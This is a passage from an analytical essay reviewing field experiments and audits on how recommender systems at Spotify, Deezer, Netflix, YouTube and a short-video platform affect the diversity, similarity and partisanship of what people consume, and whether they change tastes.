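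The test can mislead in both directions. Lena might still love jazz but stop playing it because nothing on her home screen reminds her of it. Or her taste might have shifted and then drifted back, as hedonic adaptation predicts. Her jazz listening could also continue without any change in taste. She may have learned that the genre suits her, as Tomás did with Korean thrillers. She may have saved jazz albums to her library, much as people on X can keep following accounts they found through an algorithmic feed. Or the service may have logged six months of jazz and kept recommending it elsewhere in the app. A quick return to old habits is therefore fairly good evidence against a lasting change in taste, but habits that persist have several possible explanations.

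### Two weeks of podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes an experiment on 852,937 premium Spotify users in 17 countries from April 18 to May 2, 2019. None of them had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw ten suggestions on a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half the users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

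Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, from about 0.08 to 0.10. The absolute change was small because most people ignored the shelf. The share of users who streamed at least one podcast rose from 4.8% to about 6.5%, and these extra listeners accounted for the whole increase. People who would have tried a podcast anyway streamed slightly fewer.

To measure individual diversity, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy, calculated from the share *s* of a person's streams in each of 13 categories:

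−Σ *s* ln(*s*).

Entropy is 0 for someone who streams only comedy and 0.69 for someone who splits their streams evenly between comedy and news. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, personalization narrowed individual listening, with average entropy 11.51% lower in the personalized group. It also made listeners less like one another. Aggregate diversity, measured by how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average listener's, rose by 5.96%.

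I am cautious about the narrowing. The average listener streamed only about one and a half podcasts, which leaves little room for variety. Spotify also let podcasts have several category tags, and the researchers divided each stream among its podcast's tags, so streaming one episode of a podcast with four tags gives an entropy of 1.39. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

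The experiment also affected listening in parts of the app it hadn't altered, such as search and the user's library. Streams from those places rose by 10.47%, and the people who used them listened to a slightly narrower range of podcasts there. Holtz and colleagues think this shows that recommendations have the potential to affect preferences. But Spotify hid the shelf as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast. Someone who wanted the next episode had to find it somewhere else, so we would expect some extra streams from search and the library even if nobody's taste had changed.

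Holtz and colleagues then followed both groups until July 17. The differences in streaming, individual diversity and aggregate diversity all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This happened whether listening began on the home screen or elsewhere. They conclude that, on average, people go back to the habits they would otherwise have had.

The best evidence comes from the first few weeks of May, when neither group had the shelf because Spotify had removed it after the experiment. In late May, Spotify launched the personalized version for everyone, in a less prominent position. The later weeks are less informative because the comparison group was then getting personalized suggestions too, so the two groups could have converged even if the original suggestions had a lasting effect.

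The experiment tested the after-effects of very little exposure to personalized recommendations. Many of the new listeners got only one successful suggestion before the shelf was removed, whereas the mere-exposure effect and Knight's model both depend on repeated encounters. As Holtz and colleagues recognize, we can't infer what years of a personalized feed would do from two weeks of podcast suggestions to people who had never used Spotify for podcasts.

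Still, the fading matters for Russell's argument, because a push like Omar's chess videos helps the system only if the new taste lasts. Holtz and colleagues make a similar point about business, that companies have to keep showing personalized recommendations to keep the extra engagement.

### Why experiments disagree about variety

Two other field experiments measured how recommendations affect variety, and one of them got nearly the opposite result. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied a large North American online retailer with 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. Some shoppers saw "people who bought this also bought" recommendations, and others saw none. With recommendations, sales became more concentrated on popular products, though individual shoppers sometimes bought a wider variety.

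These two effects are compatible. Suppose four shoppers each buy a different product, and the retailer then recommends the same toaster to all of them. If they all add it to their orders, each shopper buys two kinds of product instead of one, but toasters make up half of all sales. Lee and Hosanagar found something similar in the purchase records, where recommendations led people to explore new products but led similar people to the same ones. Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products rose more.

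*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment that ran for over 20 weeks on a major German news site. On some visits, a human editor ordered all of the roughly 80 articles on the homepage. On others, an algorithm chose which of them appeared fourth, based on the category the reader seemed most likely to click. As in the podcast experiment, the algorithm reduced the variety of categories each reader clicked on.

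Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across individual products, while the other two teams looked at categories of content. However, Holtz and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient for individual podcasts, the same measure Lee and Hosanagar used for products. The coefficient is higher when a few items take most of the total. Personalization lowered it from 0.692 to 0.642, so podcast listening became less concentrated by that measure too.

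The comparison groups probably explain more. Spotify's comparison group saw lists of hits, so almost any personalized list would have spread listening more widely. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, and the retailer's recommender favoured popular products because it had little data on the rest. The setting also affects how much variety each person gets. A shop's recommendations can add a second product to an order, whereas the news algorithm filled a fixed slot with more of what a reader already clicked on. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* describes the findings on diversity as often conflicting, as one would expect if "with recommendations" and "without recommendations" mean something different in each experiment.

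In the news experiment, the narrowing was larger for people who had visited the site more often, and it appeared only after a delay. Claussen and colleagues call this a dynamic reinforcement of preferences. It may reflect a growing change in readers, but the algorithm was also learning about them. It did worse than the editor with readers who had made three or fewer visits, but by 50 visits it was getting 18.5% more clicks than the editor. Even a reader whose tastes stayed fixed would therefore see a narrower selection over time, as the algorithm got better at identifying her favourite category.

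For one week, a programming error cut the algorithm off from new data on individual readers, and its recommendations soon got fewer clicks than the editor's. This is weak evidence against the explanation that the algorithm had been building strong, stable tastes. If it had, a profile that was a few days old should have worked nearly as well as a fresh one, although last week's favourite topic may have dropped out of the news. The experiment also can't settle which explanation is right by removing personalization, because it reassigned readers at each visit, so nobody went without the algorithm for long.

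### Netflix with a simpler recommender

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a model of viewing choices to about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal depends on how well it matches the person's viewing history, and rises if the homepage recommends it. They then changed the recommendations in the model and recalculated what people would watch.

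| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, Netflix's approach a decade ago | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles take more of the total. By this measure, both of the simpler systems would greatly reduce aggregate diversity. The Gini coefficient changes by only about 1% or less, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. Neither measure shows how varied one person's viewing is.

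All the figures in the table come from simulations. Zielnicki and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment, but only to check the model. For five weeks, Netflix gave eight groups of about a million users a changed mix of recommendations, for instance by showing some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the homepage, but the experiment didn't test replacing the whole recommender, which is a much bigger change.

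The model also can't show whether Netflix has changed anyone's taste. In the model, a person's preferences can depend on what they have watched, but this could be because watching a crime series makes people like crime series, or because people who already like them choose to watch them. Zielnicki and colleagues say that separating these explanations was not their main interest. Their other estimates suggest that much of the recommender's success comes from finding the right audience. When they compared people who were recommended a title with average users who weren't, about half the difference in viewing existed because the recipients were already more likely to watch it.

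### When the recommender remembers

Spotify set its podcast suggestions before the experiment began and didn't update them during it. Many recommenders learn continually from what users do, so a temporary change can have effects long after it ends.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found such effects on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a campaign from April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos urging people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender gave these videos a higher score for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each user had received one. Users saw about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed only a tiny part of their feeds.

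The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group assigned to the campaign than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The increase in total use was around 1% for six weeks and then became too small to detect.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have enjoyed. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The reminders gave it new data, and it changed their feeds after the campaign ended. The figures are therefore not proof that the videos gave people a lasting appetite for watching at night, since the users' tastes could have been the same throughout. The recommender's initial mistake resembles the self-confirming equilibrium in Knight's model.

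Several results support this explanation. After the campaign, the platform recommended a larger share of videos from categories that celebrity fans also tended to see, such as games and anime. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking system didn't control, stayed the same. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, but the increase was not significantly related to how closely a category was associated with celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertising for celebrities, one would expect a stronger relationship.

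The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The explanation predicts that the campaign would most increase celebrity recommendations for users who had previously received a moderate amount of them. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also say they can't fully rule out that the videos strengthened people's attachment to the platform. Nor do their tests clearly exclude the possibility that the reminders kept people awake for some other reason, and that people who watch at night prefer games and anime. In that case, the recommender would have changed its recommendations in response to a real change in behaviour.

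The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. I think the recommender's learning probably explains much of the persistence, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

### Separating the user's memory from the system's

Automated accounts have no tastes to change, so researchers can use them to isolate how long a recommender keeps responding to past viewing. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that when accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting that history within roughly 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly.

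To test whether a habit lasts in the listeners themselves, an experiment would have to delete the recommender's record of what they played. Suppose Lena's service stopped recommending jazz to a large group of listeners and deleted the listening histories of a random half. If that half returned to guitar bands while the others kept playing jazz, the stored histories would be sustaining the habit. If both halves kept playing jazz, the cause would have to be the listeners themselves or the music they had saved. Asking them to rate the same tracks again would then help distinguish a change in taste from a habit or the effect of having jazz saved in their libraries.

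A study at MIT could provide some of the missing evidence on long exposure. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes a plan to have 500 Americans use a browser extension on YouTube for three months. For a randomly chosen group, the extension replaces some personalized recommendations with the generic ones a logged-out visitor would see. The researchers want to know whether personalization increases engagement and reduces the variety of what people watch. They don't appear to have published results, and in mid-2026 they were still inviting people to install the extension through the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment*. According to the page, the extension records which recommendations people click, when they click and what kinds of recommendations they were shown. Those records could show whether three months of generic recommendations change what people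 choose to watch, but the researchers would also need ratings to find out whether people's tastes had changed.

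## Has streaming made musical taste more alike?

Suppose four people each have a different favourite genre, A, B, C or D. Each person plays their favourite nine times in ten and a neighbour's favourite the other time. A streaming service could change their listening in two very different ways.

| | What each person plays | Variety within each person | Overlap between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% own genre, 10% a neighbour's | Low | Low |
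| All move to A and B | 50% A, 50% B | Higher | Complete |
| Each hears only their own genre | 100% own genre | None | None |

If all four move to A and B, each person's listening becomes more varied and the group becomes more alike. If each hears only more of their own genre, the reverse happens, as it did in the Spotify podcast experiment. So we can't tell whether people are becoming more alike by measuring only individual variety. In addition, most research on music streaming measures consumption, not taste.

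### Narrow playlists, varied listeners

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how varied each user's listening was among more than 100 million paying users, who streamed songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. They used 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, to place every song in a 40-dimensional space, with songs that often share playlists close together. The method comes from language processing, where an algorithm learns about a word from the words around it. Here the algorithm treated each playlist as a document and each song as a word.

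A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the centre of her listening:

score = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*s*ᵢ, *μ*),

where *n* is her number of plays, *s*ᵢ is the position of the song in play *i*, and *μ* is the average position of all her plays. Suppose she splits her plays between two songs whose positions are at right angles. Each is 45° from the centre, so she scores cos 45° = 0.71. If the songs are only 20° apart, she scores cos 10° = 0.98. A high score therefore marks a specialist and a low score a generalist. Entropy calculated over songs would treat the two cases as equally varied.

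Anderson and colleagues measured the diversity of each user's self-chosen and "programmed" listening separately. Self-chosen music came from searches, users' libraries and playlists made by other users, while programmed listening included personalized playlists and radio stations generated from a song. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse. Diversity scores were fairly stable over time, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. Users whose listening became more diverse over that year tended to shift from programmed listening towards their own collections and playlists.

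This doesn't show that the algorithm narrowed anyone's listening, and Anderson and colleagues say the cause is unclear. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. Someone who starts a station based on one song before a run, for example, has asked for similar songs. Or a listener may become more adventurous for some other reason and start searching more, which reduces the recommender's share of her listening even if it never limited what she heard. Listeners do differ in how adventurous they are. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) found that Deezer users who said unfamiliar styles intrigued them also discovered more new music.

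The categories are imprecise too. Programmed listening includes playlists made by human editors, and a song that someone finds through a recommendation and then saves counts as her own choice from then on. The score may also be biased against recommenders. Anderson and colleagues tested one ranking method that picked songs by their closeness to the user's average position in this same space, and a recommender like that will look narrow regardless of how it affects the listener.

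Even a narrow playlist can make someone's overall listening more diverse. If Lena chooses a mix of guitar bands and folk singers for herself, and the service plays her only piano trios, her programmed listening will be much less diverse than her own choices, but the trios will make her listening as a whole more diverse.

Anderson and colleagues also found mixed evidence on whether a service gains by narrowing its users' listening. In a one-week randomized test on 540,000 users of the free version, they ordered the songs in some playlists either by popularity or by closeness to the user's past listening. Ordering by closeness raised the number of songs streamed by 26% among specialists, who listen narrowly, but only 10% among generalists. But specialists were also more likely to leave. Among the least active subscribers, specialists' departure rate over a year was 30 percentage points above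 the overall average, while generalists' was 5 points above it. If narrow listening causes people to leave, broadening it could help a long-horizon recommender retain them. But it may not be the cause, since keen music fans may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

### Editors, algorithms and the radio

*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) distinguished recommendations by algorithms from those by human editors in a year of listening by 8,639 French Deezer subscribers. The study grouped users by how they reached their music. The largest group, 62% of users, chose nearly everything themselves, and another 19% mostly did. In the third group (11%), algorithms supplied more than half of a typical member's plays, and in the last group (8%), editors' playlists supplied 38%.

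Algorithms favored less popular artists, while editors favored more popular ones. Villermet and colleagues divided artists into four popularity bands with equal total plays, so the top band contained 73 artists. Algorithms accounted for 9% of plays in the top band and 15% to 18% in the others. Editors accounted for 8% of plays in the two most popular bands and 5% in the two least popular. Both patterns appeared in every group of users, though more weakly in some.

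Villermet and colleagues measured the variety of a person's listening by dividing the number of different songs she played by her total number of plays. People who relied on algorithms repeated songs more in their algorithmic listening than on editors' playlists, while people who relied on editors did the reverse. This is partly because the more someone listens through one route, the more chances she has to repeat a song there. But users who chose nearly everything themselves also repeated songs more than equally active users who took some recommendations.

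This study and the Spotify study measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who plays a hundred similar techno tracks once each never repeats a song, but is an extreme specialist by Anderson and colleagues' score. Someone who alternates between a funk track and a Gregorian chant constantly repeats songs, but counts as a generalist. Both findings could be true if recommenders supply many different songs that sound rather alike.

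Villermet and colleagues also compared these users with 39 French radio stations. The table shows some of the results.

| | Plays going to the 73 most popular artists | Different songs per play |
|---|---|---|
| Users relying on algorithms | 17% | 0.39 |
| Users relying on editors | 29% | 0.41 |
| Users choosing nearly everything themselves | 29% | 0.28 |
| FIP (eclectic public station) | 2% | 0.60 |
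| RFM | 7% | 0.10 |
| NRJ | 41% | 0.03 |

Most stations repeated themselves far more than streaming users did, although the popularity of the songs users played was close to the middle of the stations' range. But a station plays the same songs to its whole audience. If our four listeners all switched to FIP, each would hear extremely varied music, and their listening would be identical. Deezer users hear less variety than FIP plays, but their songs differ from one user to another. Whether streaming has made people more alike therefore depends on what it replaced, which for many people was a station like NRJ.

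### What people play after they subscribe

In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) studied how streaming itself changes listening by following people as they took up Spotify. Their data came from a service that records what its members play on many platforms, including iTunes. They matched 448 people who adopted Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with 448 similar people who didn't, and compared how each group's listening changed.

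In the first two weeks, people who adopted streaming played 132% more music. About six months later they were still playing 49% more, and they heard 32% more artists and 22% more genres in a week. They also concentrated less on their own favourites, and the share of their artists who came from the regional top 500 fell by 2.4 percentage points. They replayed a smaller share of the new artists they tried but played their best new songs more than before, which suggests that they sampled widely and kept what they liked.

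Datta and colleagues favour price as the explanation. Someone who buys music pays for every extra song, whereas a subscriber can try one at no extra cost. The increase in new artists was largest among people who had previously listened to a narrow range, which suggests that cost had been holding them back. This explanation doesn't require people's tastes to have changed.

Personalized recommendation can't explain much of the result, because Spotify launched Discover Weekly, its personalized playlist of unfamiliar songs, only 12 days before the data end. Spotify already suggested playlists before then, so its recommendations may have had some effect. The adopters also chose when to join. Datta and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging beforehand, but someone who suddenly becomes curious about new music might subscribe for that reason. The sample was young and 74% male, and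 its members cared enough about music to have their listening tracked.

People can each listen to a wider variety of music and still become more alike. Knox, Datta and Bronnenberg (2017), in *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior*, pointed out that a service may have an incentive to promote the same music to everyone. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compared pairs of people around the time they adopted Spotify, and found that their listening became more similar. However, people who play more artists will overlap more by chance. If two people each pick 10 artists at random from 100, they will share one on average. If each picks 20, they will share four, and the overlap will rise from about 5% to about 11% of the artists that either has played. After adjusting for this, the paper found that adopting Spotify made people's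 listening less similar, especially among heavy users.

Promotion may still create some shared listening. Knox and Datta (2023), in *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity*, tested whether Spotify makes people's listening more alike by focusing it on promoted artists. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, concludes that streaming services appear to do this but leave aggregate diversity largely unchanged. This could fit with the 2020 result if people hear the same few promoted artists while the rest of their listening becomes more individual.

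### Countries have drifted apart

Spotify researchers found that countries came to play less of the same music, the opposite of what one would expect if streaming were making taste uniform. In *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming*, Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer (2020) analysed all streams on the service from January 2014 to October 2019, focusing on 51 countries where it had operated throughout. They used a gravity model, which economists use to predict that two countries will trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. They added terms for a shared official language and for "home bias", the extra listening that goes to artists from the listener's own country.

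Home bias rose over the period. The estimates imply that in 2014 people streamed about 14 times as much music from their own country as the model's other terms would predict, and by late 2019 about 19 times as much. Language and distance also came to matter more. Earlier researchers had found home bias falling in digital downloads, so streaming coincided with a reversal of that trend.

A change in who uses Spotify could produce the same trend. Late adopters tend to play more local music, while early adopters play more from the United States, so a country's listening can become more local as new people join, even if nobody changes their habits. Way and colleagues therefore analyzed users separately by the year they joined and by age group, and found that home bias rose in every group.

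Charts show a similar pattern. *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) tracked Spotify's daily top 200 in 39 countries from 2017 to mid-2020. The number of different songs across the charts rose until about the end of 2019 and then levelled off. Songs that charted in many countries at once became rarer. The average record label had 5.88 songs on the charts in early 2017 and about one fewer in early 2020, so the variety doesn't seem to come from a few big companies making different hits for different markets.

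But countries that were already similar became more so. Suppose that, of the four listeners, the fan of A and the fan of B live in neighbouring countries and both end up playing A and B, while the fan of C and the fan of D both end up playing C and D. The two listeners in each pair now play the same music, but the pairs no longer have any music in common. Whether this counts as homogenization depends on which listeners one compares.

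Bello and Garcia doubt that tastes changed fast enough to explain the trend. They think it more likely that cheap recording and distribution let far more artists release music, including some whom labels would once have turned down, so people could find local music that suited tastes they already had. Another possible cause is Spotify's recommender, which might have steered people towards artists from their own country after the company announced more personalized playlists in 2019. But the divergence began in 2017, and charts on iTunes, where people buy songs, followed much the same path. This counts against Spotify's recommender being the only cause, though the two platforms may influence each other. The sound of chart music also became more varied once streaming arrived, according to *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?*, which covers ten countries up to 2015.

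More recent work by Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, and the writer Chris Dalla Riva points to a similar conclusion. They conclude that music has become more local as streaming has gone global, according to *Your Next Favorite Artist Will Be Your Neighbor* in Can't Get Much Higher. In *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music ‘glocalisation’ trends*, they identify large European countries as the main beneficiaries of this trend.

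### How much is due to recommendation?

Cheap access is the best-supported explanation for broader individual listening, because Datta and colleagues observed the change as people gained access and before most personalized features existed. The causes of the divergence between countries are harder to separate, because Spotify's staff were changing its playlists over the same years. According to *Platform Power Struggle* (2024), the company used its growing number of playlists between 2017 and 2020 to test and promote proportionately more songs from independent labels. That could have made the charts more varied without any change in the algorithm or in what people like. Bello and Garcia add that New Music Friday, a popular set of national playlists, favours local artists.

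Ageing matters more for the variety of each person's listening than for the trend in home bias, which appeared in every age group. In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues (2022) studied four years of listening by 100,000 American subscribers. The number of different tracks played was equal to 16% of total plays among those aged 18 to 24 and about 26% among those aged 55 to 64. Yet by a measure like Anderson and colleagues', the younger group's listening was more diverse. As a service's users get older, they may therefore seem to explore more by one measure and narrow by the other. These are mainly differences between people of different ages, so they may partly reflect when people grew up.

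The diversity of people's listening also varies with where they live. *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations* (2025) covers 2.5 million listeners in France, Brazil and Germany. In larger cities, individuals listened more broadly and the population's shared repertoire was also more diverse. Recommenders could contribute to this difference between cities and small towns by learning from local habits, but they seem unlikely to have created it.

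Recommendation's remaining role is probably modest, at least in the short run. Algorithms accounted for 14% of plays in the Deezer sample, and Bello and Garcia put the figure for Spotify at up to a fifth. If an algorithm changed every song it chose but people's own choices stayed the same, at least four-fifths of listening would be unaffected. The effect could grow over the years as people save recommended songs and replay them, and those plays would be recorded as the users' own choices. None of these studies randomly assigned people to listen for years with or without personalized recommendations, so the size of that slower effect is unknown.

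## Do YouTube and TikTok lead viewers to narrower or more extreme videos?

Russell's main example was political extremism, and researchers looking for it on real platforms have mostly studied YouTube and, more recently, TikTok. Some measure exposure with sock-puppet audits, in which automated accounts follow a script and record what the platform recommends to them. Others mainly measure consumption, by tracking what a panel of real people watches. Neither method measures what viewers like or believe. To measure that, researchers have to run experiments in which they ask viewers.

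Neither a bot audit nor a viewer panel can by itself separate the algorithm's effect from the viewer's own preferences. Suppose a bot always plays the top recommendation, and 10% of the videos it plays are partisan. The audit would give this same result whether the person the bot stands for would have watched 5% partisan videos without recommendations, in which case the recommender doubled her share, or 20%, in which case it halved it. A panel shows what she watched, but not what she would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else.

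### Commenters who moved to the far right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) used 72 million comments to track how people moved between channels. It compared large media channels with channels from three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertains white-supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

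Among people who commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017 and whom the researchers could track, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018. The share was roughly 5% among people who had commented only on media channels' videos. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups' videos.

This is good evidence that part of the audience moved, but weak evidence of why. The Alt-right audience was growing fast, so it isn't surprising that much of it came from the most similar channels. People may also have watched Alt-right videos long before they first commented on one. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a viewer who starts at an Alt-lite channel and follows five recommendations at random. The viewer reached an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time by following recommended channels, but only about 0.05% of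 the time by following recommended videos. The researchers caution that these recommendations came from a few months in 2019 and weren't personalized.

### What real viewers watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) searched the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 for three signs that recommendations were driving people to far-right videos.

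The first was how people reached the videos. Immediately before far-right views, people were on another YouTube video 36% of the time and on a website outside YouTube 41% of the time. For left-leaning news, they were on another YouTube video before 40% of views. The researchers count the YouTube homepage separately, at 8% of far-right views, but YouTube recommends videos there too, so recommendations could account for 44% of far-right views or somewhat more.

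They also checked whether far-right videos became more common as a session went on, since a longer session gives the recommender more chances to steer the viewer. They found no such increase in sessions of at least 20 videos. This is evidence against viewers being led to extremism within a single session, but a change over months could be too slow to show up within any one session.

Finally, they found that people who mostly watched far-right news on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that their interest didn't depend on YouTube. But Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, point out that YouTube's recommendations can also draw on what Google's trackers record on news sites, so reading a far-right site may lead to far-right recommendations.

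The panel data didn't include the recommendations people saw. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded them with a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in the second half of 2020. They labelled some channels "extremist", such as David Duke's, and others "alternative", such as Joe Rogan's. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. 85% of the views of extremist videos and 93% of the views of alternative ones came from people who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type.

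Chen and colleagues also defined a "rabbit hole" precisely, by adding conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

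The last row looks negligible as a share of visits but less so as a share of people. About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video during the study, so up to a fifth of those viewers may have had at least one such event in a few months. The definition also counts only first steps, so if a recommendation leads someone to subscribe, none of their later views of that kind of channel can count as a rabbit hole. But watching one recommended video doesn't mean that someone has been radicalized.

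Participants who had expressed hostile sexism in a 2018 survey spent far more time on both types of channel in 2020. Their attitudes came before the viewing that the study recorded, but not necessarily before they started using YouTube. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender and said that watch time from recommendations of borderline content had fallen by half. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most susceptible to such content may have been radicalized before that change.

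### Why bots and people get different results

Audits, however, have often found that blindly following recommendations leads to more partisan content. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), for example, bots watched videos of one political leaning, and the researchers then recorded the bots' homepages and had them follow a trail of "up next" recommendations. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West asked how the audits' finding could be true if recommendations aren't the main way people reach extreme videos.

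They answer that people, unlike bots, turn down recommendations. Suppose Greta can choose among 100 videos, 10 of them far-right. She values each far-right video at 1 and each of the others at 10, and she picks videos with probability proportional to those values. From the whole catalogue, she would pick a far-right video 10/910 = 1.1% of the time. If a recommender shows her 20 videos, 3 of them far-right, she picks a far-right one 3/173 = 1.7% of the time, while a bot that clicks at random does so 15% of the time.

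The bot and Greta then start to get different recommendations. The system offers the bot more far-right content because its clicks resemble those of the few users who watch a lot of it. Greta clicks like most other users. If the system cuts her far-right recommendations to 1 in 20, she will pick a far-right video only 0.5% of the time, less often than she would with no recommender.

Ribeiro and colleagues call a topic "amplified" for a user if she watches more of it than she would when choosing freely from the whole catalogue, and "deamplified" if she watches less. If *m*ⱼ is what video *j* is worth to her, the benchmark for topic *q* is

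Σ *m*ⱼ over the videos in *q* ÷ Σ *m*ⱼ over all videos.

One study simulated 600 users and 600 videos across five political positions, with a recommender that suggests what similar users watched. When users clicked at random after starting with one far-right video, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users followed their preferences, they never watched extreme videos more than the benchmark, and on average watched them less. Nothing in the model depends on politics, so the same would happen with any topic few people want, such as Japanese carpentry.

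The simulation shows that the two sets of findings can both be true, but not that it explains what happens on YouTube. Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an existence proof, since they tried only one set of parameters. The simulation also can't test Russell's claim, because Greta's tastes are fixed. If each far-right video she watched made the next one worth more to her, the 1.7% figure might rise.

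### Bots that copy a person, then stop

Hosseinmardi et al. combined the two methods in 2024 using what they call counterfactual bots. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, 32 of them centrist and 93 with varying amounts of far-right news. They ran the following experiment for each history.

1. The researchers took 120 videos that the person had watched in a row.
2. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them.
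3. One bot then watched the person's actual next 60 videos.
4. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.
5. The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, and subtracted the scores of the recommendation-following bots from those of the bot that kept copying the person.

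A positive difference means that the person watched more partisan videos than the bot that left the choice to YouTube. The difference was positive under all three rules, but it was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. When the bot followed the top sidebar video, each extra far-right video increased the difference by about 0.003, so 20 of them would increase it by 0.06. The standard deviation of the scores across videos was 0.08. The difference didn't change over the 60 steps, so the bots weren't drifting towards the extremes. A separate test with far-left histories gave similar results.

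The researchers call the gap the user's "preference", but it can include the effects of earlier recommendations. Suppose the videos Erik watches would have averaged a score of 0.05 if YouTube had never recommended anything. Years of recommendations gave him a taste for partisan videos, and his average is now 0.20. A bot with his history follows today's recommendations and averages 0.12. The researchers would attribute the difference of 0.08 to Erik's preference and conclude that the recommender moderates his viewing, although its earlier recommendations are the reason he watches partisan videos. Comparing Erik with the bot can show the effect of current recommendations, but not of the earlier ones that shaped his taste.

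A recommender could also produce this pattern without any tendency to moderate people's politics. If it matched 80% of its suggestions to the viewer's usual level of partisanship and filled the rest with popular, neutral videos, someone at 0.20 would get an average of 0.16 and someone at 0 would still get 0. Real viewers also choose which suggestions to watch. If Erik always picked the most partisan of the 30 videos in his sidebar, the list would be supplying his partisan viewing even though its average was moderate.

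A recommender could deliberately polarize users even if its recommendations are moderate on average. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the agent made left-wing users more partisan by showing them right-wing posts, which would have lowered the average partisan score of what they saw. There is no sign that YouTube does this, but scoring how partisan videos are doesn't measure their effect on viewers.

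Still, the experiment is good evidence against the simpler worry that YouTube in 2023 would lead a heavy far-right viewer to more extreme videos if he followed its recommendations. The result doesn't apply to YouTube before the 2019 changes, and the viewing histories came only from desktop users.

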